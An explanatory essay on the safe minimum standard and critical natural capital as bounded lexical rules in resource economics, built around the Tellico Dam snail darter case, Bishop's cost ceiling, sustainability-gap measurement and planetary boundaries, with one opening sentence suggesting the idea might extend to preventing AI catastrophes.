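# The safe minimum standard and critical natural capital as bounded lexical rules

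## What problem are these rules meant to solve?

The safe minimum standard is a rule from resource economics under which a society keeps enough of a resource to make its irreversible loss very unlikely, unless the cost would be intolerable. Critical natural capital is the part of nature that performs essential functions that neither manufactured goods nor other parts of nature can replace. Both ideas put avoiding one kind of loss ahead of the usual weighing of costs and benefits. This kind of priority might also be appropriate for preventing catastrophes caused by AI systems, meaning mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

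The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows why anyone would want such a rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building it on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the fish biologist David Etnier found a previously unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood, which was the only place the fish was then known to live. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later, and in 1975 the Secretary of the Interior listed the snail darter as endangered.

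Opponents of the dam sued. By the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* in 1978, the dam was nearly finished, and the trial judge had found that stopping it would waste about $53 million of the $78 million spent by then. The majority still held that the Act forbade TVA to fill the reservoir. They reasoned that Congress regarded the value of an endangered species as "incalculable", so a court could not weigh even $100 million against it.

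### How cost-benefit analysis would treat the dam

An economist would normally start by calculating. In cost-benefit analysis the analyst lists the effects of each option, puts a money value on them, weights uncertain effects by their probability, discounts later effects to their present value, and recommends the option with the largest expected surplus:

expected net benefit = Σ p(s) × [B(s,t) − C(s,t)] / (1 + r)^t

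The sum is over possible states of the world s and years t. B and C are benefits and costs, p(s) is the probability of state s, and r is the discount rate.

In January 1979, government economists compared finishing the Tellico reservoir with removing the earthen part of the dam and developing the valley around a free-flowing river. They did this for a committee that Congress had set up to consider exemptions from the Endangered Species Act. Their staff report is in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Proceedings of the Endangered Species Committee* (1979).

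| Annual value, $ million | Reservoir | River |
|---|---|---|
| Measured benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining capital and running costs | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in private use | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Measured net benefit | −0.72 | −1.19 |
| Snail darter | not measured | not measured |

The table excludes the money already spent on construction because no decision could recover it. Both options lose money, but the reservoir loses about $0.47 million a year less. The staff put no price on the fish or on the Cherokee and colonial sites that the reservoir would flood, and they declined to draw an overall conclusion. Based on their figures, the choice depends on whether the fish and the rest of the unpriced valley are worth roughly half a million dollars a year more than the unpriced benefits of a lake.

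The figures are less solid than they look. The staff annualised the land at a private discount rate of 10 percent and everything else at the government's 6⅝ percent. At 6⅝ percent, the same $40 million of land would cost about $2.8 million a year, and both options would show a small surplus. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1978) announced an earlier report that found benefits exceeded the remaining costs under either option, but that none of the schemes would be worth starting from scratch.

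Better data or an agreed discount rate could settle such disputes. The loss of the fish is harder to handle because nobody could undo it, nobody knew how likely it was, and most of the people who would bear it were not yet born.

### Irreversibility

People usually call a loss irreversible when restoring the earlier state would be impossible, or extremely difficult on any relevant timescale. Irreversibility is therefore partly a matter of cost, since a cleared forest may grow back if enough money is spent, but no amount will bring back an extinct fish. Permanence alone does not justify special care. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet no one proposes a policy to prevent it. He argues that the word "irreversible" covers two more precise ideas.

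One problem, which comes from economics, is that some losses close off later choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic statement of it in a 1974 paper, which imagined officials deciding whether to open a redwood forest to clear-cutting before they knew what the forest was worth. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a dam yields 6 units of benefit in each of two periods. The river yields nothing in the first period and, in the second, either 20 units or nothing, with equal chances, depending on what biologists discover about its fish in the meantime. Building now is worth 12 and promising never to build is worth 10, so building is better if those are the only choices. But a planner who waits can keep the river if it proves to be worth 20 and build in the second period if it proves worthless. Waiting is therefore worth half of 20 plus half of 6, which is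 13.

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open. It arises when costs or benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. A cost-benefit analysis can and should include it.

Sunstein presses a weakness in this argument. Money spent on precautions is also gone for good, and a precaution against one irreversible harm may cause another, as when a country that gives up coal builds nuclear plants. Irreversible losses therefore often lie on both sides of a decision. For example, in the Tellico Dam case, the trial judge who sided with TVA wrote of an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", meaning the money spent on construction.

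Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics, where the loss of a species is irreversible because the species is unique and people do not value it in the way they value a sum of money. He thinks option value fits climate change better and uniqueness fits extinction better. He also insists that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable, since people will give up only a certain amount to protect an endangered species. This seems right. Uniqueness is a reason to treat a loss separately from ordinary gains and losses, but it does not justify unlimited sacrifices to prevent it.

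### Unknown probabilities

The planner who waited for news about the river needed to know that the chances were equal. Without that probability, the planner could not have calculated the 13 or anything else that depends on p(s) in the formula. The economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and what is now called Knightian uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes or can estimate them reliably, as with a fair coin. Under Knightian uncertainty, they may know what could happen but have no reliable probabilities for it. The textbook publisher CORE Econ makes the same distinction in *Prudential policies to address fundamental uncertainty about environmental tipping points*, and notes that the usual calculation of expected costs and benefits is impossible under such uncertainty.

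The snail darter's later history shows how little evidence experts had in the 1970s. TVA's biologists searched widely and found no other population, and the trial judge thought it "highly probable" that the reservoir would jeopardize the species. Congress then exempted the project from the Act, and the gates closed in 1979, according to TVA. The darter disappeared from the main channel of the Little Tennessee but survived elsewhere. Biologists had been moving fish to other rivers since 1975, and surveys found previously unknown populations. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took the fish off the endangered list in *Removing the Snail Darter* (2022), judging that reproducing populations probably existed in at least 16 places.

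A genetic and anatomical study, *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (2025), has since concluded that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, a fish described in 1886. This might not have changed the ruling, since the Act also protects subspecies and distinct populations, as Legal Planet's *What is a species* (2025) observes. But it does mean that in 1978 no one could have given a defensible probability of extinction, and that the experts were mistaken, or at least unsure, about what would go extinct. The fish's survival does not prove that the Court's critics were right, because some of today's populations descend from fish that TVA moved during the dispute.

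There is even less evidence on the collapse of whole systems. CORE Econ notes that today's societies have avoided irreversible environmental collapse, so they have almost no experience to help them estimate how likely it is. The same reasoning applies more strongly to human extinction, and hence to the worst AI outcomes, because there are no past cases to count.

CORE Econ compares the problem to looking for the best view from a clifftop in a strong wind after sunset. If the best spot is at the edge, and the edge is hard to see, a sensible person gives up some of the view and steps back. Resource economists call the dangerous ground the critical zone. Once a society has decided how far back to stand, the economist's job changes from finding the best spot to finding the cheapest way to keep that distance.

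### People who are not yet born

Discounting greatly reduces the weight given to distant losses. At the 6⅝ percent rate that the Tellico staff used for most items, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $1,600 today, and at the 10 percent rate they used for land, it is worth about $73. Their calculation also covered only 50 years, although extinction is permanent.

Later generations will probably be richer and know more, which is a reasonable argument for giving their interests less weight when money can compensate for a loss. Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein quotes, saw no sense in making today's relatively poor pay for the problems of their wealthier descendants. The argument is weak when the loss is a species, because greater wealth cannot bring it back.

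Pricing is a further difficulty. Analysts commonly value an unpriced good by asking living people what they would pay for it, including what they would pay just to know it exists or to keep the chance of using it. Future people cannot be asked, yet much of the value Congress had in mind in 1973 would go to them. The House committee behind the bill called species "potential resources" and gave the example of a chemical, important for regulating human ovulation, that researchers first found in a common plant.

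### Putting one aim first

If no one can price the loss or estimate its probability, one response is to rank avoiding it first instead of weighing it against other aims. Strict lexical priority ranks aims the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, and later letters count only when the first letters match. Likewise, any gain on the first aim, however small, outweighs any gain on the second. The Supreme Court read the Endangered Species Act much like this when it found that Congress meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

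If a strict ordering puts saving the fish first, decision-makers don't have to put a price on the fish, but they must give up any number of hospitals for the slightest improvement in its prospects. A bounded lexical rule gives the first aim priority only until the sacrifice passes a stated limit, called the cost ceiling. Above that ceiling, decision-makers may weigh the first aim against the others.

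The safe minimum standard is a rule of this bounded kind. People often confuse it with the precautionary principle, but its ceiling on cost most clearly separates the two. Under the best-known version of that principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This is guidance about when to act on incomplete evidence. The term "cost-effective" doesn't limit spending, because a measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, however expensive the goal.

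Incomplete evidence does not favour early action as clearly as the principle implies. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a society that consumes a possibly toxic good over two periods, with damage that grows with total consumption. They asked how the prospect of learning more before the second period should affect consumption in the first. Waiting lets people fit their effort to what they learn, but it also exposes them to a larger risk in the meantime. That risk outweighs the benefit of waiting, and so justifies cutting back at once, only if people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, exceeds twice their aversion to risk. If relative risk aversion is constant, it has to be below 1. Gollier and his colleagues call such conditions restrictive but plausible. Their model also starts from a probability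 that people revise as evidence arrives, so it does not cover Knightian uncertainty, where there is no reliable probability to start from.

Unlike the Rio wording, the safe minimum standard requires those who apply it to name the level of the resource they will maintain and to accept that they will give the resource up if the cost is too high. A few versions of the precautionary principle come close to this. Gollier and colleagues, for example, cite a 1995 French law that calls for measures against large and irreversible environmental damage "at an acceptable cost", which implies a limit on cost but does not specify it.

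## What did Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop propose?

The agricultural economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced the safe minimum standard in his book *Resource Conservation* (1952). He trained in Germany, where farmers saw caring for the soil as part of farming, and joined the University of California in 1938 after becoming disaffected with the Nazi regime. Vaughn (1997), in *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation*, reports that he was already writing about the "permanency of destructive exploitation" in 1938. While the book was in press, he explained its argument to California farmers in the forty-page *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951). In 1978 the economist Richard Bishop, who also wrote with him, applied the standard to endangered species and stated the limit on cost that most economists now attach to it.

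### Staying out of the critical zone

The argument covers renewable resources, such as soil, groundwater, plants and animals. What people take now affects how much there will be later. Often the damage is easy to repair, as when a rancher rests or reseeds an overgrazed range. But some of these resources have a critical zone, which Ciriacy-Wantrup called a "danger zone" when he wrote for farmers. If use pushes a resource below that zone, restoring it is very expensive or impossible. Nobody could bring back the passenger pigeon once its breeding stock was gone. Pumping too much groundwater can compact the basin that holds it or let in salt water, and gullies can soon make a field too expensive to farm.

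In most of these cases he meant economic irreversibility, a loss that people could undo only at a cost their society would not pay. What a society will pay depends on its technology, wants and institutions, so whether a loss is irreversible can change. He noted that some abandoned soils, once thought too expensive to restore, had returned to cultivation because farm prices rose.

*Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) uses a diagram to show how this differs from biological irreversibility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pasture in good condition yields 100 units of forage a year. Below 30 units, the native grasses are gone for good. At 50 units, reseeding would still work but would cost more than anyone will pay, so 50 is the economic threshold. Nobody knows that figure exactly, and a rise in the price of beef or a better way of reseeding would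 change it. A cautious manager therefore treats 50 to, say, 65 as the critical zone and keeps the pasture above 65. Seidl and Tisdell complain that several later economists ignored the zone and assumed that someone could calculate the threshold and let the resource run down to it.

Ciriacy-Wantrup accepted estimating the costs and benefits of each level and choosing the best as a theoretical ideal, but he thought Knightian uncertainty made it unattainable. He compared the public's position with a farmer's. A sensible farmer turns down the plan with the highest likely profit if a bad guess about prices could bankrupt the farm, and chooses a more flexible plan that earns less. However, a farmer stays flexible by holding cash and renting land on short leases, which tends to run the soil down, while a nation does so by keeping its soil, because losing it closes off uses that later generations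 may need.

He went further and suggested that narrowing a society's resources could threaten its existence, as overspecialisation had supposedly ended earlier civilisations. He admitted that nobody could be sure the loss of any particular farmland would endanger national prosperity. His case for the standard doesn't depend on such a large historical claim, only on the possibility of a very large, irreversible loss whose probability nobody can reliably estimate.

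### Practices and least cost

A government could define the standard by results, such as a yearly limit on erosion in cubic feet per acre, or by practices, such as terracing slopes, leaving a certain number of seed trees per acre or capping wells properly. Ciriacy-Wantrup generally preferred practices because people can adapt them to local conditions, and because a single figure for "use" means little on a farm with many products. He accepted quantities where they were workable, such as a maximum number of animals on a range.

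Seidl and Tisdell think later writers largely missed this point. Biologists can rarely say how small a population can safely become, so a standard that depends on the exact number is hard to set. Seidl and Tisdell add that traditional communities often regulate how, where and when people may fish or hunt, but not how much they may catch. However, following the approved practices doesn't guarantee the result. Terraces that hold the soil in ordinary years may fail in an unusually wet one, so someone still has to check the condition of the land.

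In a passage that Seidl and Tisdell quote, Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that once the standard is set, people must meet it at the lowest total cost to society. In a 1961 article on water quality, he proposed keeping enough dissolved oxygen in rivers for fish to live. Officials could then compare the costs of different ways to reach that level without putting a price on everything people value about a clean river.

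### The small-cost premise

The standard will lead people to take some precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Ciriacy-Wantrup counted this wasted effort as the standard's cost, which he called moderate compared with the possible losses. He wrote that it was also moderate compared with what countries spend on national defence and on preventing epidemics, which are also precautions against dangers that may never occur.

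Ciriacy-Wantrup had some grounds for expecting the standard to cost little. Farmers in northern and central Europe kept their soil far above the critical zone because it was profitable, and private owners already managed large areas of American land at or above the standard. In most places, then, the standard would change nothing. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, reports two conditions that Ciriacy-Wantrup attached to this expectation. The threat has to come from human activity, since holding back a natural process may be expensive, and people have to act before the situation is desperate. Bishop adds that protecting a species should usually be cheap because only a remnant population has to survive.

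Nobody can check the premise that the standard costs little relative to the possible loss if, as Ciriacy-Wantrup also believed, the loss is almost impossible to measure. The comparison with defence spending shows that a country could afford the standard, but not that the standard is worth its cost. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the premise still holds. In the 1950s, conservation problems were mainly local, and most land use probably met the standard already. Depletion is now far more advanced and spread across the world, so they expect keeping to the standard to cost much more.

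The premise also helps to explain the most absolute-sounding sentence in the book, which Seidl and Tisdell quote. Ciriacy-Wantrup wrote that the standard "should actually be realized under all conditions". For farmers, he wrote more mildly that it should be "striven for under all conditions as the first step". The surrounding passage is about the order of conservation goals, although the first sentence on its own looks like strict lexical priority. A government should first keep resources out of the critical zone and then consider whether further conservation would bring more benefits than costs. Someone who expects the first step to be affordable has little reason to explain what should happen if it is ruinous.

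He still came close to treating the standard as absolute, because when protection imposed a high private cost, he would change who paid and keep the protection in place. If zoning to protect a city's watershed would rule out nearly every other use of the land, he wanted the public, or a utility district under close public control, to own the land. Where a required practice was a burden on farmers, he was open to compensating them.

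### Bishop's proviso

In his 1978 article, Bishop made the limit explicit by stating that society should adopt the safe minimum standard unless the social costs of doing so are unacceptably large. As Seidl and Tisdell point out, he immediately added that deciding what is "unacceptably large" goes beyond economics.

Bishop explained why he wanted a limit in his 1977 working paper. Ciriacy-Wantrup had likened the standard to a strategy in game theory that minimises the largest possible loss. Bishop objected that this could commit society to spending $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million, however unlikely that loss was. He argued that people don't behave like that when they drive or run businesses, and neither do governments when they plan defence. "Obviously to live is to take chances," he wrote. He preferred to compare the standard to fire insurance, which a homeowner buys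 if the premium is small but may go without if it is unacceptably large.

Bishop's main example was the California condor, a vulture of which about 50 remained. Its last major nesting area seemed promising for oil and gas, and drilling there would almost certainly have killed off the species. Bishop estimated that protecting the condor meant giving up about $3 million a year from development, mostly from oil. He thought this figure was probably too high, because it assumed that oil would stay at around $10 a barrel and because oil left in the ground could still be sold later. The sum was perhaps one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He argued that economists could offer such comparisons, but society had to decide whether the cost was acceptable.

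The effect of the proviso is easiest to see in symbols. Let B_d be the yearly value of development and B_p the yearly benefits of preservation that analysts can measure, each after subtracting its direct costs. The measurable net cost of protection is then

N = B_d − B_p

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, society protects the species only if N is zero or less. Under strict lexical priority, it protects the species whatever N is. Under Bishop's rule, it protects the species as long as N is no higher than a cost ceiling, C. At Tellico, N was about $0.47 million a year, according to the government economists' figures. Someone applying Bishop's rule would have asked whether that was too much for the country to bear, without needing to put a price on the snail darter.

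Bishop acknowledged that careful cost-benefit analysts could reach much the same conclusion. John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, two leading environmental economists of the time, knew that their methods left out some benefits of preservation, such as option value and the value people place on a species' existence, so they gave preservation the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the measurable net cost of saving the condor is $1 million a year. They would allow development only if the missing benefits were probably worth less than that.

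The two approaches differ in what C means. For Krutilla and Fisher, C is an analyst's judgement about benefits that are real but hard to measure, and better research could improve it. For Bishop, C is the sacrifice that people alive today are willing to make to spare later generations an uncertain but possibly large loss. Research can show what they would be giving up, but it cannot settle how much they owe later generations.

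The proviso turns a nearly absolute objective into a bounded lexical rule by adding an escape clause, which allows the standard to be set aside when keeping it costs too much. Bishop supplied the test but identified the decision-maker only loosely, as the present generation acting through its established institutions. Ciriacy-Wantrup had warned that conservation measures can backfire if farmers expect them to lapse after the next election. A vague escape clause carries a similar risk, since a developer who expects an exemption has less reason to plan to meet the standard.

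Another problem is that a ceiling on the cost of protecting each species doesn't limit the cost of protecting all of them, and hundreds of small sacrifices might add up to one that nobody would accept. A critic had raised this objection to an earlier version of Bishop's condor study. Bishop replied that most threatened species would cost far less to protect than the condor, which nested over possible oil fields, but he agreed that the issue needed more research.

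### Did anyone mean an unconditional rule?

In *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Bishop and Scott argue that advocates of the standard never intended it as a rigid constraint, though some economists dismiss it as one. They concede that writers are not always explicit about this, but suspect that most could imagine circumstances in which society ought to accept an extinction. As evidence of Ciriacy-Wantrup's view, they cite his description of the standard as "an objective of conservation policy", which presumably allows other objectives to take precedence.

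That is thin evidence about the 1952 book, but the evidence about Ciriacy-Wantrup's later views is better. Bishop's working paper attributes the insurance comparison to Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1967 article and to a 1970 study of the California tule elk that he wrote with William Phillips. Bishop also thanks Ciriacy-Wantrup for reviewing an earlier draft. If Bishop described the comparison fairly, Ciriacy-Wantrup had come to accept some limit on cost a decade before the proviso appeared in print. By 1997 the two versions had merged so completely that Vaughn presented the cost limit as part of the original standard.

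### How later writers read the standard

Bishop and Scott quote Alan Randall and Michael Farmer's proposal that relaxing the standard should require "a serious and searching decision process". Randall and Farmer wanted to take biodiversity out of routine bargaining, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. On this reading, ordinary decisions are based on cost-benefit analysis, within limits set by the standard.

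Randall defended the limit from three ethical starting points, which Rolfe (1994) summarises. A utilitarian should worry about people who squander species for short-term gains that they or their descendants will regret. Someone who sees justice as a fair contract can imagine negotiators who don't know which generation, or even which species, they represent. Those negotiators would want species to survive. Someone who believes in moral duties can accept a duty to make large sacrifices for nature, but not unlimited ones, because duties to people also count. This agreement is a good argument for having a limit, but it helps less in deciding when the limit can be set aside because, as Rolfe points out, the three approaches may not agree on what makes a cost unbearable.

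Bryan Norton and Michael Toman would leave choices with modest or short-lived effects to markets and ordinary policy, and send choices with large, lasting and irreversible effects to a public process that considers the safe minimum standard. Seidl and Tisdell stress that everyday economic decisions may not override the limits that process sets. Bishop and Scott emphasise that the process can still decide against the standard. Together, these accounts describe a rule that binds developers and agencies but not the public as a whole.

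Toman had drawn the boundary earlier in *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability* (1992), an article in the magazine *Resources*. He plotted possible damage to nature by its size and by how hard it would be to reverse, with a line separating the damage that society rules out in advance from the damage it is willing to trade off. An ecologist worried mainly about irreversibility would place the line almost entirely by how hard the damage is to reverse, whereas an economist who discounts the future heavily might leave little or nothing on the forbidden side. Toman's line shows which damage protection takes priority over but sets no limit on what that protection may cost, so a government that adopted it would still need something like Bishop's ceiling.

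Other writers, including Robert Berrens and colleagues in a 1998 article that Seidl and Tisdell cite, associate the standard with a change in the burden of proof. Developers would have to show that a project is ecologically harmless, instead of conservationists having to show that it is dangerous. Critics object that nobody can prove harmlessness absolutely, and Seidl and Tisdell answer that the law can decide separately who must prove something and how strong the proof must be. However, releasing a developer from the standard because a project is safe differs from Bishop's proviso, which concerns cost. A developer might prove that a project is safe even though stopping it would cost little, or admit that a project will destroy a species and argue that stopping it would cost too much. A government could accept either argument, but it needs to specify which one it accepts.

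Bishop and Scott offer a looser reading. They describe the standard as, at least up to a point, a "soft constraint" that analysts impose to find out what full protection would cost. That cost is the "price tag" for not leaving future generations with the uncertainty. This reading makes the standard easier for other economists to accept, but a price tag alone gives protection no priority, since a legislature could read it and still choose the dam. Bishop and Scott preserve that priority only because they also think preservation may be sensible when its measured benefits fall short of its costs.

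In *Ulysses Revisited*, John Rolfe (1995) goes furthest in bringing the standard back within cost-benefit analysis. Randall had compared the standard to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. Rolfe answers that Ulysses knew what would happen if he weren't tied, so he could justify the ropes by their costs and benefits. He argues that if people undervalue nature because they are short-sighted, analysts could correct for that in their valuations. If people undervalue it out of ignorance, a fixed rule makes little sense, because new information could never change the decision. Rolfe concludes that the standard may work best as a signal to examine costs and benefits more closely. In his view, it rests on the same public preferences as cost-benefit analysis and will often lead to the same result.

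Rolfe's point about ignorance is a good argument against a rule that can never be set aside. It is much weaker against Bishop's rule, since new evidence can change what the standard requires or show that protection costs more than anyone thought. Rolfe's own proposal, closer study, is useful when the missing facts can be found, but it has trouble with the cases the standard was designed for. Bishop argued that nobody could know what the condor might be worth to people a century later, and a longer cost-benefit report would not have changed that.

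### The institutional objection

Seidl and Tisdell think the debate after 1978 lost much of what Ciriacy-Wantrup had proposed. He described the standard as a social objective, and he wanted any study of conservation policy to begin with the institutions that shape how people use a resource. He discussed many of these institutions in his work for farmers, including property taxes, insecure leases and fixed loan payments. Each can push farmers to exhaust land they would look after under different terms. Reforming these institutions might keep the land out of the critical zone without a large sacrifice from anyone.

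Seidl and Tisdell object to treating the cost of the standard as a given, because it depends partly on rules that a government can change. Following the German economist Ulrich Hampicke, they also ask for whom a cost is unacceptable. Hampicke argued that a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the problem in many conservation disputes in developing countries, because protection looks unaffordable mainly when its cost falls on people who have very little.

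The criticism applies better to some of Bishop's successors than to Bishop, who had said that economists could not settle what was unacceptable. Several later writers treated his proviso as an invitation to settle it with cost-benefit analysis. Seidl and Tisdell would rather have communities set standards through discussion, but they acknowledge that people differ in their beliefs about the danger and in how much risk they will accept, that some of those who stand to lose may never be heard, and that in practice someone often has to impose the final choice.

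## Which natural capital is critical, and how strictly must it be kept?

Bishop's condor and Ciriacy-Wantrup's topsoil were single resources already picked out as worth protecting. A government that wants to apply a safe minimum standard across a whole economy must first decide which parts of nature need one. Economists took up that question in the late 1980s by treating nature as a form of capital. *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital* (DesRoches 2020) traces the term "critical natural capital" to members of the London Centre for Environmental Economics, who used it at that time for the parts of nature essential to basic life support.

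Capital is a stock that yields a flow of goods or services. Machines and buildings are manufactured capital, and economists usually also count people's skills and knowledge as capital. Natural capital is the stock of forests, fish, soils, minerals, water and working ecosystems. It supplies raw materials and absorbs waste. It also keeps the climate stable and filters ultraviolet light, and production would be impossible without these two services.

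### Three constraints on a society's capital

The economist Robert Berrens distinguishes three constraints that a society might accept for the sake of later generations: no decline in its total capital, no decline in its total natural capital, or no decline in any critical asset. Suppose a region owns made capital worth $100 million, a timber forest worth $40 million and a groundwater basin worth $20 million. Nothing else could supply the region's drinking water, so the basin is critical. The region is considering four plans.

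| $ million | Made | Forest | Basin | All natural | Total | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 160 | |
| Factory plan | 120 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 165 | Total capital |
| Replanting plan | 105 | 45 | 15 | 60 | 165 | Total capital, natural capital |
| Logging plan | 110 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 165 | Total capital, critical assets |
| Cautious plan | 105 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 165 | All three |

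Weak sustainability requires only that total capital doesn't decline, so its supporters could accept any of the four plans. The economist Robert Solow, its best-known defender, held that people today don't owe the future any particular thing. Strong sustainability is the view that made capital can't fully replace natural capital. Some of its supporters want to maintain natural capital as a whole, and others only the critical assets. As the logging plan shows, a region can protect every critical asset and still run down its natural capital overall.

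Keeping total natural capital constant protects little if analysts measure it in money. If the price of timber rose by half, the forest in the example would be worth $60 million, and the region could empty its groundwater basin without reducing the total. Holland (1994), in *Natural Capital*, gives the example of a road through a wilderness, which might count as an increase in natural capital because it makes the land useful to people. Özkaynak, Devine and Rigby (2004), in *Operationalising Strong Sustainability*, add that the total depends on who has money to spend, since people with higher incomes can pay more for the places they like. A change in the distribution of income could therefore raise or lower the total even if the land and water stayed the same.

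Özkaynak and her colleagues also found that environmental economists such as David Pearce accepted constraints on critical assets in principle but rarely specified any, and in practice concentrated on the money value of the whole stock. Ecological economists, who see the economy as part of a larger physical system, prefer to set minimum levels for particular assets in physical units. In the example, that would mean a minimum water level in the basin. This approach doesn't require a price, but someone has to decide which assets get a minimum and where to set it.

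### From an asset to a gap

The best-known procedure for identifying critical natural capital comes from a European research project. *A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) describes it. A lake that supplies a town with drinking water and receives phosphorus from farms and sewage can illustrate the steps.

1. Analysts describe the characteristics of the asset, such as the lake's depth, inflow, water chemistry, plants and fish.
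2. They list the functions that these characteristics make possible. The lake is a source of water and fish, a sink for waste, a support for other living things and a place to swim.
3. They judge which functions are critical. A function is critical if nothing else could replace its contribution to welfare, if its loss would be irreversible, and if losing it would risk "immoderate losses", a phrase that Ekins and his colleagues take from Ciriacy-Wantrup.
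4. They set a standard for each critical function. It can be a minimum condition of the asset, such as water clarity, or a maximum pressure on it, such as 50 tonnes of phosphorus a year.
5. They subtract. If 80 tonnes now reach the lake each year, the sustainability gap is 30 tonnes.

Analysts can then work out the lowest cost of closing the gap with current technology. If farmers can cut 20 tonnes at $100,000 a tonne and the sewage works can cut the other 10 at $400,000 a tonne, the monetary gap is $6 million a year. Adding up these gaps for every function and dividing the total by national income gives a rough measure of how far a country is from sustainability.

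The physical gap is more informative than the monetary gap. If the cost of sewage treatment fell by half, the lake's monetary gap would shrink to $4 million even though just as much phosphorus was flowing in. A more serious problem is that Ekins and colleagues define a monetary gap only for reversible damage. If a country lets a fish species die out, no sum would close the gap, so the national total leaves out the kind of loss that the safe minimum standard was meant to prevent.

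Steps 3 and 4 need more judgement than the arithmetic suggests. Ekins and his colleagues expect natural science to settle most standards for pollution and harvesting, but they also want to preserve landscapes of special beauty or cultural importance, where the criteria include rarity and popularity. For some functions they doubt that a threshold can be found, and they would record only whether conditions are getting better or worse. They also think that all the functions that regulate ecosystems are probably critical, because nobody knows how natural systems would work without them. Some species in a habitat may be redundant, but biologists can't reliably say in advance which ones. Ekins and his colleagues therefore advise analysts to be very cautious about calling anything non-critical. This is sensible advice, but it makes the list of protected assets longest where the least is known, which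 raises the cost of protection.

### Measuring countries and the planet

Ekins later worked on a version for comparing countries. Usubiaga-Liaño and Ekins (2021) explain in *Monitoring the environmental sustainability of countries through the strong environmental sustainability index* that countries still lacked adequate measures of environmental sustainability. They based their Strong Environmental Sustainability Index on the Environmental Sustainability Gap framework, which also measures the distance between present conditions and a standard.

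Any index of this kind has to combine its scores in a way that respects the limits on substitution. Suppose a country scores 100 out of 100 for clean air and 20 for groundwater. The ordinary average is 60, which treats clean air as a substitute for water. A geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is about 45 and penalises the weak score more. Reporting only the lowest score, 20, allows no substitution. Some ecological economists compare policies in a similar way. Özkaynak and colleagues describe a "veto threshold", under which an option fails if it does badly enough on one indicator, however well it does on the others.

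Planetary boundaries apply limits of this sort to the whole Earth. In 2009 the earth scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues named nine processes that keep the planet in the fairly stable state of the past 11,000 years or so, and proposed a limit for most of them. The boundary for carbon dioxide was 350 parts per million, when the air already held 387. The boundary for extinctions was 10 species per million each year, when the actual rate was more than 100. They estimated that the world had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle.

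Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have now been crossed, according to the Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), from the climate platform We Don't Have Time, lists them as climate change, biosphere integrity, land-system change, freshwater change, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals, and ocean acidification. All seven are at their worst recorded levels. The other two, the ozone layer and airborne particles, are still within their limits and are the only ones that have improved over the past decade. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2025) reported the same count a year earlier.

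The rise from three to seven reflects changes in measurement as well as decline. Nobody had quantified the boundary for chemical pollution in 2009, and researchers have since changed how they measure several others. Crossing a boundary also raises risk by degrees. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities are in a high-risk zone, while land, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. A planetary boundary therefore resembles the upper edge of Ciriacy-Wantrup's critical zone, where a cautious manager would stop. People can cross it and survive for some time, but they don't know how much further they can safely go.

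### Does any natural capital really have no substitute?

Limits on particular assets make sense only if something about those assets is irreplaceable. DesRoches argues that the usual definitions of critical natural capital fail to explain what makes an asset irreplaceable. Some definitions include whatever a group needs to survive, without explaining why nothing else would do or what a substitute would have to be like. Others include whatever people value highly, which is too broad, since a community may hold a grove sacred without depending on it for survival. DesRoches prefers to call an asset critical only if people both need it to survive and value it highly, and he tries to define the survival condition precisely.

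He starts with the conditions that a group needs from its environment, such as enough water and enough oxygen. Each condition X is 1 if the environment meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The environment is viable, Y = 1, only if every condition holds:

Y = min(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Weak sustainability adds up society's assets, so more of one can make up for less of another. In this formula, the lowest value determines the result, so extra oxygen does not help people who have no water. If chemists invented a liquid, T, that did everything water does in the body, the water condition X₅ would become max(X₅, T), and water would no longer be critical. Whether an asset is critical therefore depends on the time, the place and the available technology.

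In *Some Truths Don't Matter*, DesRoches (2019) adds that a full substitute must also leave people at least as well off. Desalinated seawater would do the same job as the region's groundwater, but it would be only a partial substitute if it cost so much that people became poorer.

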